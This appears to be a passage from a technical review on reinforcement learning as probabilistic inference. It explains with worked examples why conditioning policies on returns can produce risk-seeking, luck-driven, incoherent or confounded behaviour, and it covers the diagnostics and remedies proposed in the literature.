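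But exponential utility does not fully describe the posterior policy. An agent that maximized it at temperature 1 would gamble every time, while the posterior policy gambles 94% of the time. Bhole and colleagues show that conditioning produces the maximizing policy only if the designer repeats it, using the policy from each round as the prior for the next. Their result does not establish what a single round of conditioning optimizes when the dynamics are stochastic.

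Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, keep the true dynamics and look for the policy whose distribution of trajectories is closest to the distribution given optimality. They measure closeness with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order that includes the KL divergence at order 1. Their main theorem shows that minimizing this divergence is equivalent to optimizing an exponential utility with a term that rewards randomness in the policy. The resulting policy avoids risk when the order is above 1 and seeks risk when it is below 1.

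As the order approaches 0, the best policy approaches the posterior policy, which therefore sits at the extreme risk-seeking end of the family. The result has to be a limit, because at order 0 itself every policy that gives each action some probability scores the same. In the running example at temperature 1, the family gives these probabilities of gambling:

| Order of the divergence | Attitude to chance | Probability of gambling |
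|---|---|---|
| 2 | Avoids risk | 0.7% |
| 1 (KL divergence) | Neutral | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | Seeks risk | 63% |
| Approaching 0 | Seeks risk (posterior policy) | 94% |

In exact inference, the temperature controls both how random the policy is and how it treats the environment's chance events. The order allows these to be set separately. The variational repair is based on order 1. Ito and Kashima prove that every order gives the same policy in a deterministic environment. This is not obvious, because the policy is random and so the return still varies between episodes.

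### When optimism is worth having

Some researchers want an agent to be optimistic, because an agent that doesn't yet know its environment has to try actions that look poor on average in case one of them turns out to be good. A small change to the running example shows why this can help. Suppose the gamble is a machine that either gives a reward of 10 every time or never gives any, and the agent assigns the first possibility a probability of 0.1. For a single episode, the average reward is still 1 and the score is still 7.70.

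The two cases differ over many episodes because one try is now enough to tell which kind of machine it is. An agent that tries it once, then keeps whichever action is better, expects a total of $5.5N - 4.5$ over $N$ episodes. Always playing safe yields $5N$, so trying the machine once is better on average if there are more than nine episodes. With the original gamble, each try lowers the expected total by 4, and the agent learns nothing from it because it already knows the odds.

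So optimism about facts the agent can learn is useful, but optimism about recurring chance events is harmful. The usual form of control as inference doesn't make this distinction. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that it doesn't account for the agent's uncertainty about its environment, so the agent can explore badly even in very simple problems.

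In one test problem, one action pays 1, and another pays either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. Many other actions pay slightly less than 1. An agent with more than a few episodes left should try the unknown action once. Soft Q-learning, a common algorithm based on control as inference, replaces the unknown reward with its average of 0, so it rarely chooses that action over the many that pay almost 1.

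Regret is the total reward lost compared with knowing the best policy from the start. The ideal agent's average regret is 1.5, while soft Q-learning's regret grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

The proposed remedy, K-learning, averages the exponential over the agent's beliefs about the value of each action. At temperature 1, the unknown action scores $\log(\tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12 e^{-2}) = 1.33$, which is more than the known payment of 1, and regret stays below about 2.2 however many actions there are. This is the same formula that produced the gambler's bad choice, now applied to what the agent doesn't know. In the general algorithm, the bonus for an action shrinks each time the agent tries it. The original gamble's score stays at 7.70 even after a million tries, because experience doesn't change a known probability of 0.1.

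A related paper, *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), notes that once the agent is certain about its environment, lowering the temperature does recover the ordinary expected values. Lowering it is safe here because the exponential is never applied to the environment's own randomness.

Exploration is harder when the informative state is many steps away. In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) use a chain of states in which the last state gives a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Each step along the chain gives a tiny negative reward, and the agent can leave at any point. Soft Q-learning is equally likely to stay or leave at every state, so the expected number of episodes before it first reaches the end roughly doubles with each added state.

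Walking partway and then leaving makes no sense under either hypothesis. If the last state pays +1, the agent should go all the way, and if it pays −1, the agent should leave at once. The paper therefore defines optimality as a real event, that the best policy for the true environment would visit this state and take this action, and computes its probability from the agent's beliefs. An agent that has taken one step along the chain then infers that it should continue to the end, and reaches it within two episodes on average. VAPOR, the paper's practical approximation, reaches the end in the first episode.

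*Tractable Optimism* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the risk-seeking calculation itself. An established exploration strategy is to consider every model of the environment that fits the data and choose the policy that does best under the most favorable one. Its average regret per episode falls towards zero, but searching over policies and models together is usually too hard to compute. Replacing the hard limits on the search with KL penalties turns the problem into the one that the posterior policy solves, which has a convenient formula. The paper derives an approximate objective from it, which is the expected cost minus a multiple of the variance in cost across the plausible models, so the variance acts as a bonus for exploring.

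The derivation of the bonus averages over chance within each model before exponentiating, so only disagreement between models produces a bonus. The penalized problem doesn't separate the two in this way. It penalizes departures from the estimated transition probabilities, which include chance events whose odds the agent already knows. It would therefore treat a coin that the agent knows wins one time in ten as optimistically as an untested guess. The paper also leaves open whether the regret guarantee survives the change to penalties, and how to keep an agent safe when optimism draws it towards situations it knows little about.

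Piray (2026) proves in *Not all uncertainty is alike* that ignorance of an option's value and noise in its payoffs should push exploration in opposite directions. The agent chooses between several options whose underlying values drift over time and whose payoffs are noisy. If the noise is fixed, the value of trying an option never falls as the agent's ignorance of it grows. More noise never raises that value when ignorance is fixed, because each payoff then reveals less. The second result follows because an agent that sees clean payoffs could always add noise to them and copy the decisions of an agent that sees noisy ones, but the reverse is impossible. Drift increases the value of exploring because it makes old knowledge out of date.

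Piray then derives an exploration rule from the exponential optimality variable. Payoff noise cancels out of the formula, except where it adds to the agent's remaining uncertainty. In simulations with four options and 200 choices, this rule had an average regret of 164, compared with 59 for a policy that never explored on purpose. Replacing the exponential with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, produced a rule that explores noisy options less and had an average regret of 39. *EUBRL* (2025) instead adds a second invented variable for the agent's uncertainty, so that uncertainty enters the reward separately.

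## Testing a return-conditioned policy for luck

A designer who uses the exponential label controls the agent's preference for high returns through the temperature. A return-conditioned policy lets the designer control it more directly, by choosing a target return when the agent runs. The designer first trains one model on all the recorded episodes, good and bad. As the running example showed, a poorly chosen target makes the agent gamble, and in some tasks even the best target does not make it choose well. The designer can detect many of these problems before relying on the agent, sometimes from the existing records alone.

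### Training on returns that already happened

Most reinforcement learning methods predict a return from an action. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed the reverse, a model that predicts an action from a desired return and a time limit. Even a bad episode is useful for training this model, because an episode that returned 3 is a correct example of how to get a return of 3.

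Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working version. In a small task, the model can simply count:

$$P(a \mid s, R, h) = \frac{N_a(s, R, h)}{N(s, R, h)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded stretches of behaviour that start in state $s$, last $h$ steps and return $R$, and $N_a$ is the number of those that begin with action $a$. In a larger task, most combinations never occur in the records, so a neural network learns to approximate the ratio.

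Decision Transformer applies the same idea to a fixed dataset, and bases each prediction on a window of recent steps instead of the current state alone. At every step, the network also receives the return-to-go, the total reward from that point to the end of the episode. During training, this number is calculated from the rest of the recorded episode. When the agent runs, the designer chooses the first value, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as closer to imitation than to ordinary reinforcement learning, since the network never estimates an action's average return.

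Subtracting each reward from the target has odd effects when rewards depend on chance. Suppose the agent plays the running example twice in a row, and the designer asks for a total of 10, the best average that any policy can achieve over two rounds. The agent plays safe in the first round with probability 85%, because most recorded pairs of rounds that totalled 10 were two safe payments. It then needs 5 more and plays safe again. In the other 15% of cases it gambles in the first round, and it gambles again whether it wins or loses. After a loss it still needs 10, and after a win its remaining target is 0, which only the gamble has ever returned. Overall, its average total is 8.8.

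According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), designers generally set the first target above the theoretical maximum return to push the network towards high rewards, although a target far too high or too low hurts performance. In the running example, no episode matches a target above 10, so a network given such a target will gamble every time if it extrapolates from the nearest recorded return.

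### Why more data does not help

In the running example, a target of 5 produced the best policy, but only because the gamble never paid exactly 5. In the gambling task of Paster and colleagues, one of the gambles can pay the same as the safe action. The task has three actions, and the behaviour policy chooses each a third of the time. The safe action always pays 1. Half the time, one gamble also pays 1, but its large losses bring its average down to −2.5. The other gamble averages −5 and never pays exactly 1.

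Suppose the designer asks for 1, which is the best achievable average. In 600 episodes, 200 safe choices and about 100 gambles return 1. The policy therefore plays safe two thirds of the time and gambles one third of the time, and its average return is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) = -0.17.$$

Collecting 600 million episodes would leave these proportions the same, so the policy would do no better.

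Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of this task. Its best average return was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across three training runs, while Conservative Q-Learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, reached 1. They also found that, on a simplified version of the tile-sliding puzzle 2048, training on the full dataset of five million steps instead of 5% of it did not improve the return-conditioned policy.

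### How much chance the method tolerates

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target. An episode has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the network is assumed to have learned the conditional distribution exactly. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the behaviour policy's episodes have exactly the target return.
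- **Near determinism.** For each state and action there is one usual reward and next state, and the environment departs from them with probability at most ε. The starting state may be random.
- **Consistency.** After each step, the target falls by exactly the reward received.

The average target minus the policy's expected return is then at most

$$\varepsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2.$$

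The ratio ε/α matters most. Even if surprises are rare, luck may account for every episode that reaches the target when those episodes are just as rare. If ε is zero and some recorded episodes achieve the best possible return, conditioning on that return gives an optimal policy.

To apply the bound to the running example, we divide returns by 10 so that they lie between 0 and 1. The gamble usually returns 0 but has a different outcome one time in ten, so ε is 0.1. For a target of 10, α is 0.05 and the bound is 0.1 × 22 = 2.2, which is uninformative because the shortfall cannot exceed 1. The true shortfall is 0.9. For a target of 5, α is 0.5 and the bound is 0.4, while the true shortfall is zero.

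Long episodes leave very little room for chance. With 100 steps and a target that one episode in ten reaches, the bound stays within a tenth of the maximum return only if ε is at most about 1 in 12,000. The policy may still do well on a task with more randomness, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples in which the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

They also give an example in which no target works. One action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise both pay nothing. (The paper uses a general ε where I have put 0.1.) The behaviour policy chooses the good action only 10% of the time. In 1,000 episodes, the typical counts are these:

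| Action | Episodes | Returned 1 | Returned 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Bad | 900 | 90 | 810 |

Conditioned on a return of 1, the policy takes each action half the time and averages a return of 0.5. Conditioned on 0, it takes the bad action almost every time. The records contain no other returns, and the best policy averages 0.9.

This problem differs from the gambler's. The designer wants a return of 1 here, and conditioning on it raises the average return from 0.18 to 0.5, as Russo's guarantee requires. The policy falls short because conditioning scales each action's old probability in proportion to its chance of returning 1, and the bad action starts with nine times the probability of the good one. Chance still plays a part, because in a deterministic version the bad action would never return 1 and conditioning would eliminate it immediately.

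### Failures without any chance

A return-conditioned policy can also fail in a deterministic task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one in which the first choice leads to one of two places. In the rich place, the right action earns a reward of 1 at every step, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. In the poor place, the right action earns 0.5, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. A wrong action in either place ends the rewards.

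Collecting a return of 3 takes three right actions in the rich place, which happens one time in 1,000, and six in the poor place, which happens one time in 64. Episodes that returned 3 therefore came mostly from the poor place, and the same is true of every whole-number target below $H/2$. Only targets above $H/2$ favor the rich place, because the poor place can't reach them. The behaviour policy achieves such a return about once in $10^{H/2}$ episodes, so a 20-step task needs around ten billion episodes to produce one.

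Dynamic programming avoids this problem because it estimates the value of an action from the estimated value of the next state. It therefore needs examples of each step, but not of a whole episode in which everything went right.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues confirmed the effect with neural networks. In their task, a point moved around a plane with a goal in the center, and the data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. They tried three reward functions. In the first, each step in the goal earned a reward of 1 and each step in a ring around it earned -1. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so positive returns were very rare, and neither of the two return-conditioned methods learned to get one. Both methods also struggled when only the goal gave a reward. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, though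 still not as well as IQL, a dynamic programming method.

The same comparison on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for learning from fixed records, gave mixed results. Dynamic programming methods did better on most of the datasets, with their largest lead in a maze task that required joining pieces of different episodes. Decision Transformer did better on 25 human demonstrations with a simulated robot hand, where the data was good but scarce. On a related dataset with 5,000 episodes, dynamic programming did well again. None of these tasks had stochastic dynamics, so a return-conditioned policy can score poorly for reasons other than luck.

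### Asking for at least a certain return

A designer can also ask the policy for any return above a threshold. Schmidhuber's original proposal included commands such as "obtain more than this reward". Training only on the top few percent of episodes has a similar effect.

In the running example, 550 of the 1,000 episodes returned at least 5, and 50 of those were gambles. An agent conditioned on a return of at least 5 therefore gambles one time in 11 and averages 4.64, which is better than the 4.33 from the faithful label. But if the designer asks for more than 5, only the 50 winning gambles qualify, so the agent gambles every time.

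Russo gives a formula that explains both results. It compares the gain in the designer's real objective from conditioning on a substitute, such as a threshold, with the gain from the faithful label, when the new policy makes one decision:

$$\frac{\text{gain from the substitute}}{\text{gain from the faithful label}} = \frac{\text{discrimination of the substitute}}{\text{discrimination of the faithful label}} \times \text{alignment}.$$

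Discrimination is the square root of the action-influence. Alignment is the correlation, across the behaviour policy's actions, between success rates under the two definitions. With two actions, alignment is either 1 or −1, unless one definition gives both actions the same success rate.

| Definition of success | Discrimination | Alignment | Probability of gambling | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
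| Faithful label | 0.67 | 1 | 1/6 | 4.33 |
| At least 5 | 0.82 | 1 | 1/11 | 4.64 |
| More than 5 | 1.00 | −1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The rule with the highest discrimination gives the worst policy. It separates the two actions most sharply but ranks them in the wrong order.

With more actions, the change is gradual. Russo's example has 100 slot-machine arms that pay between 0 and 1. One arm averages 0.9 and nearly always pays close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payments cluster near 0 and 1. The behaviour policy pulls all the arms equally often.

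Conditioning on the faithful label raises the average payment only from 0.504 to 0.507, because the special arm's success rate is less than twice that of the others. A threshold of 0.8 separates the arms better, since the special arm passes it 92% of the time and a typical other arm about 30%. At 0.99, the order reverses, with the special arm passing only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 6%. Russo finds that moderately high thresholds beat the faithful label by a wide margin, and that very high ones make the policy worse than the behaviour policy.

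A sensible threshold is therefore one that a reliably good action usually passes. Finding one requires some knowledge of how each action's returns vary.

### Comparing the target with the result

The simplest test is to run the policy with many targets and plot the average return against the target. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal return-conditioned model as a family of policies, one for each target. If each policy achieved its target on average, all the points would lie on the diagonal.

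In the running example, the agent averages a return of 5 when the target is 5, but it averages 1 when the target is 0 or 10, because both of those targets make it gamble. Each plotted point has to be an average over many episodes, since a single winning gamble with a target of 10 would lie exactly on the diagonal, where return equals target.

Chen and colleagues published such plots for Decision Transformer. On every Atari game and simulated robot task they tried, the target and achieved returns were highly correlated, and on some tasks they matched almost perfectly. Paster and colleagues made the same plots for stochastic tasks and found no such agreement. In their version of 2048, where the agent gets 1 for creating a 128 tile and 0 otherwise, the policy succeeded only about 60% of the time at best. Their corrected method, ESPER, reached about 80%.

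A gap between target and result has several possible causes. For example, the target may be higher than any return in the records, or the data may be too thin, as in the ring task. A point on the diagonal may still come from a poor policy, since the agent may deliver a modest return when a much better one is available. The test also requires running the agent, which may be expensive or unsafe.

### Looking for luck in the records

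A second check needs only the existing data. The designer takes a state and action, counts how often each next state followed in all episodes, and repeats the count using only the episodes that met the target. If the selected episodes were no luckier than the rest, the two sets of frequencies will match.

Paster and colleagues proved that this comparison shows whether a target is reliable. With unlimited data, a policy conditioned on an outcome achieves it every time if and only if knowing the outcome would not change the probabilities of the next states, given the history and the actions so far. In the running example, 10% of all gambles win, but 100% of the gambles in episodes that returned 10 won, so a target of 10 fails. A target of 5 passes because the episodes that returned 5 contain only safe choices.

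Counting works only if the same states recur. In a larger task, the designer can train two models to predict the next state, one of which also sees the episode's final return. If seeing the return improves the predictions on held-out episodes, the return contains information about luck. (The return must not simply reveal a reward that the next state would show anyway as a result of the agent's later actions, so both models need the same history and the comparison should be made on chance events.)

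In a deterministic environment, knowing the return can't improve predictions of the next state, because the current state and action already determine it. Paster and colleagues trained several agents on the gambling task, each conditioned on a different learned summary of the episode. The agents whose summaries helped most in predicting the next state performed worst.

The check can also raise a false alarm. In the running example, the policy conditioned on a return of at least 5 fails the check because every gamble in the selected episodes won, yet it is better than the policy from the faithful label. The check shows that luck helped select the episodes, but not whether the lucky action is bad.

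### Splitting a return into skill and luck

To find out whether the lucky action is a bad one, the designer can divide each return into parts. Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat the environment's chance events as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature. Write $V(s)$ for the behaviour policy's expected return from state $s$. Without discounting of later rewards, the return $G$ of any episode is

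$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t A(s_t, a_t) + \sum_t B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The advantage $A$ is the change in expected return when the agent takes a particular action instead of following the behaviour policy. Nature's advantage $B$ is the further change when the environment moves to a particular next state instead of an average one. The sum of the $A$ terms over an episode is the skill, and the sum of the $B$ terms is the luck. Two people who buy tickets in a fair lottery show the same skill, even if one wins a million dollars.

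In the running example, the behaviour policy averages 3, and its episodes split as follows:

| Episode | Average | Skill | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | +2 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamble, won | 3 | −2 | +9 | 10 |
| Gamble, lost | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The episodes with the highest return show poor skill and a lot of luck. Averaging the skill column over the episodes that a target selects gives −2 for a target of 10 and +1.64 for "at least 5", so the false alarm disappears. In a task with one decision, this average equals the change in expected return from conditioning. With several decisions, it is only a guide, because the selected episodes visit lucky states too often.

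The luck terms are hard to estimate because they must average to zero over the possible next states, and the designer usually doesn't know the probabilities of those states. Pan and Schölkopf train another network to compress the possible transitions into a small set of codes, then average over the codes. The split is therefore only as accurate as the learned model of the environment.

A simulator that can replay the same chance events allows a more direct measurement of luck's effect. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) studies a language-model agent that handles customer requests in a simulated back office where tools sometimes fail. Each eligible call has a 25% chance of a fault, and about three quarters of episodes have at least one. Sakib fixes eight schedules of faults, runs the agent eight times under each, and computes the luck share, the fraction of the variance in reward that the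 schedule explains.

Sakib warns that the rest of the variance is not pure skill, because the same fault may ruin one attempt and leave another unharmed, depending on what the agent does. In the running example, if we fix the coin in advance, the behaviour policy averages 7.5 with a winning coin and 2.5 with a losing one, which gives a luck share of 26%. The split into advantages attributes 53% of the variance to luck. The luck share is lower because it leaves out the interaction between the coin and the agent's choice, since the coin matters only when the agent gambles.

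### Why the usual benchmarks missed the problem

The inventors of upside-down reinforcement learning knew that chance could be a problem. Schmidhuber mentioned the danger of being misled by "a few lucky past experiences" and suggested using expected rewards as commands in probabilistic environments. Srivastava and colleagues noted that their way of choosing targets assumes the agent can repeat a recorded return with high probability. They left arbitrarily stochastic environments to future work.

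The standard tests of return-conditioned policies seldom involved much luck. Paster and colleagues point out that Atari games and simulated robot locomotion are deterministic or nearly so. A good score on such a task is weak evidence of how the agent would handle less predictable settings, such as a conversation or a busy road.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, give a theoretical reason for the good scores by proving that these methods are near-optimal when the dynamics are close enough to deterministic. Around some stochastic environments, however, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can make performance change abruptly. They measure performance by how often the agent reaches the goal it was given, so even the near-optimality result does not protect a designer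 who asks for a return achievable only by luck.

Benchmarks have changed slowly. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) reports that Decision Transformer had more than 2,000 citations by June 2025, and describes a thorough comparison with other methods, based mainly on D4RL and a set of robot manipulation data. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) criticizes earlier comparisons for ignoring randomness or adding it only after training on deterministic data. It compares Decision Transformers with Conservative Q-Learning in a simulated mobile phone network that includes randomness from the start. *STORI* (2025) provides a benchmark and a classification of kinds of randomness.

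Games add another source of luck, since a return may be high only because the opponent played badly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) replaces the observed return with a value that assumes a capable opponent and averages over chance events. This consistently improved worst-case returns across a range of stochastic games.

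*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) tests goal-conditioned imitation on a simulated robot that navigates by laser sensor. The experimenters replaced some of the robot's actions with random ones during both training and use. When they replaced 7.5% of actions, the robot barely improved with training. Lucky arrivals at the goal probably explain only part of this, because the noise also corrupts the actions the robot learns to imitate. Separating the two effects would require a comparison in which the records show the action the robot actually carried out.

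## Allowing for the difference between the policy in the data and the policy being run

Conditioning on success can mislead an agent even if every action has a single, certain result. The records show how well each action worked for the behaviour policy, but the same action may work differently for the new policy. The behaviour policy may have chosen badly later in the episode, which makes good plans look bad, an error called incoherence. It may also have known something the new policy doesn't, which can make an action look much better or worse than it is, an error called confounding.

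### A ridge path and a forest path

Karwowski and Douglas illustrate incoherence with a mountain race. A runner chooses between a ridge path and a forest path, and each path later forks. On the ridge, going up leads quickly to the finish and going down ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches reach the finish, but slowly. A fast finish always counts as a success, a slow one counts with probability 3/4, and a fall never counts. The behaviour policy takes each branch half the time.

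In the records, the ridge therefore succeeded half the time and the forest three quarters of the time. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{ridge} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.75} = 0.4.$$

But at the ridge fork, the conditioned policy always goes up, because no successful runner went down. A runner following this policy would therefore succeed every time they took the ridge. The policy still avoids the ridge 60% of the time, because half of the earlier runners who took it fell into the chasm.

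The overall success rate rises from 62.5% to 85%, as Russo's guarantee requires. All the improvement comes from the choice at the ridge fork. The choice of path gets worse, because the probability of taking the ridge falls from 50% to 40%. If a developer tried to sharpen the finished policy by always taking its most probable action, every runner would go through the forest and the success rate would fall to 75%.

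Incoherence makes an agent too cautious, the opposite of the gambler's mistake, because the agent undervalues actions that depend on good choices afterwards. It also contributes to the failure that Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe in the rich and poor places, where the behaviour policy rarely made the right choices in the rich place.

Douglas and colleagues introduced the idea with a card game. In each of three rounds, the player picks a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Random players who open with a diamond win a quarter of the time, so the conditioned policy opens with one only a third of the time. But after opening with a diamond, it always picks diamonds in the other two rounds. If the game required a fourth diamond, the policy would open with a diamond only one time in five.

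The error can be worse when the records mix strong and weak players. If a few experts and many novices open a game in the same way, a player who uses that opening is probably a novice. A predictor will therefore forecast a poor result from the opening, even if the system using the predictor would play the rest of the game like an expert.

### Measuring the mismatch

Karwowski and Douglas measure incoherence by comparing a policy with the choices that its own future performance would support. Write $\tilde Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the logarithm of the probability of success after action $a$, if the policy $\pi$ itself makes all the later choices. These values define a comparison policy,

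$$\pi^\delta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\tilde Q^\pi(s,a)/\delta)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\tilde Q^\pi(s,a')/\delta)},$$

where δ is a temperature that controls how strongly the comparison policy favors the better actions. The incoherence is the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits at each step and added up over the episode:

$$\kappa_\delta(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi^\delta(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right].$$

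In the race, the conditioned policy would succeed every time on the ridge and 3/4 of the time in the forest. At δ = 1, the comparison policy therefore takes the ridge with probability 1/(1 + 0.75), or 57%, while the conditioned policy takes it with probability 40%. The two policies agree at both forks, so the incoherence is

$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.571} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.429} = 0.059.$$

A coherent policy is not necessarily the best one. A runner who took the ridge 57% of the time and always went up at the fork would have zero incoherence at δ = 1, but would succeed only 89% of the time.

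### Bringing the policy into line with itself

Karwowski and Douglas compare three ways to reduce incoherence. The most direct is to retrain the policy on its own behaviour. The developer runs the conditioned policy, records what happens and conditions on success again. Taking the ridge always succeeds in the new data, so the probability of taking it rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75), or 47%.

Lowering the temperature gives the same result without new episodes. If the reward at the end of the race is the logarithm of the probability that the finish counts as a success, halving the temperature squares that probability. A slow finish then counts with probability 9/16, while fast finishes and falls keep their values of 1 and 0. The ridge still scores 1/2 under the behaviour policy, so the probability of taking it becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5625), again 47%.

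The remaining method is to add the logarithm of each action's probability under the conditioned policy to that action's original reward, then condition the original behaviour policy again. In the race, this adds log 0.4 to the reward for the ridge and log 0.6 to the reward for the forest. Exponentiating these terms recovers the probabilities, so each action gets the weight it would have had if the conditioned policy had produced the data. The probability of choosing the ridge is again 47%.

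Karwowski and Douglas prove that these methods always agree in deterministic environments. Conditioning $k$ times gives the same policy as dividing the temperature by $k$, or as folding the posterior into the original reward at each round after the first. A faster version adds each new term to the previous round's reward instead. This doubles the effective reward each time, so three additions give the same policy as eight rounds of conditioning.

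The table shows how the race changes with repeated conditioning.

| Rounds of conditioning | Probability of taking the ridge | Success rate | Incoherence at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 85% | 0.059 |
| 2 | 47% | 87% | 0.021 |
| 3 | 54% | 89% | 0.002 |
| 4 | 61% | 90% | 0.003 |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0.560 |

Karwowski and Douglas suggest using incoherence to monitor training. They conditioned a random policy four times on each of 140 small, randomly generated tasks. Within a task, return rose as incoherence fell, with an average correlation of 0.98. But the race shows that incoherence can be misleading over a longer run if δ stays fixed. The best policy has much higher incoherence than the early ones, because the comparison policy at δ = 1 still takes the forest 43% of the time. Lowering δ as the policy improves avoids this problem.

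With stochastic dynamics, retraining and folding still agree, but lowering the temperature can give a different policy. Suppose a slow finish is a full success with probability 3/4 and a complete failure otherwise. Each final outcome then counts as a success with probability 1 or 0, so squaring these probabilities changes nothing. The probability of taking the ridge stays at 40% at every temperature, while retraining still raises it to 47%.

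The methods also disagree in the running example. With the exponential label at temperature 1, a second round of conditioning raises the probability of gambling from 94% to 99.5%, while halving the temperature instead raises it to 99.95%. Neither method helps, because the label favors the gamble.

Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, conditioned it on winning and had it play a random opponent. It averaged 0.71 points when it moved first, with a win worth 1 point and a draw worth half. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised this to 0.83. Reduced incoherence may explain only part of the gain, because repeated conditioning makes better actions more likely even in tasks with a single decision.

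### When the records contain hidden knowledge

A small change to the running example shows how confounding works. The coin that decides the gamble now lands before the agent chooses, and the player in the records can see it. The player gambles when the coin will win, which happens 10% of the time, and otherwise plays safe. In 1,000 episodes, the typical counts are these:

| Action | Episodes | Returned 10 | Returned 5 | Returned 0 | Average return |
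|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamble | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A new agent that can't see the coin will average 1 if it always gambles, although every recorded gamble returned 10. In the original example, an agent that maximized the average recorded return would have played safe. Here it would gamble too, because the recorded average for gambling is higher than the new agent would get.

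Conditioning on the faithful label also reduces the average return. An agent that copied the player's overall frequencies, gambling 10% of the time without seeing the coin, would average 4.6. Conditioning raises the probability of gambling to 18%, which brings the average down to 4.27. This doesn't contradict Russo's guarantee, which requires the state to include everything the behaviour policy used to choose its actions.

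Language models can make the same mistake with their own text. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model treats its guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and continues accordingly. Researchers call this an auto-suggestive delusion.

### Treating the agent's own actions as interventions

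Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, propose treating what the agent observes as evidence and what it does as an intervention. An intervention sets an action from outside, so the action reveals nothing about the hidden facts that would normally have influenced it. Write $z$ for the hidden fact and $o$ for the outcome. The two calculations are

$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_z P(o \mid z,a)\,P(z \mid a), \qquad P(o \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_z P(o \mid z,a)\,P(z).$$

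They differ only in the probability they give to the hidden fact. In the example with the visible coin, ordinary conditioning infers from a gamble that the coin will win, so it predicts a return of 10 with certainty. The intervention leaves the probability of a winning coin at 0.1:

$$P(\text{return } 10 \mid \text{do}(\text{gamble})) = 1 \times 0.1 + 0 \times 0.9 = 0.1.$$

Ortega and colleagues give an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which. A model trained on the expert's choices predicts a prize in whichever box the model itself opens. Treating the action as an intervention instead gives a probability of 1/2. They point out that setting a goal can cause the same error, because the designer's choice of a target is not evidence of where the prize is.

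The error can grow as the agent keeps acting. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates the expert isn't told which machine is best, so it starts by giving each a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises to 33%, despite the loss. If it updates only on the payoff, that probability falls to 8%.

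In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls each, the model that learned from its own choices mostly played the wrong machine. The model that treated its choices as interventions moved towards the best machine in all three. It uses a form of Thompson sampling, an established exploration method. At each step, it draws a machine at random, using its current probabilities of each being the best, then acts as the expert would if that machine were the best.

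To use this correction, a designer has to know which facts influenced the recorded actions and which facts the actions influenced. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, ordinary conditioning would be correct. We can't always tell this from the records alone. The table with the visible coin would look the same if the gamble always paid 10 and the player chose it at random 10% of the time. Gambling would then be the best action, but more data of this kind wouldn't help us distinguish the two cases.

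If the designer can add the hidden information to the agent's observations, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. An expert can also be present during training. The agent chooses an action and experiences its result, while the expert says what it would have done in the same situation. The agent learns to predict the expert's choice without treating its own past choices as the expert's. Ortega and colleagues note that ordinary recordings don't allow this, because they show what happened after the expert's action, not the agent's.

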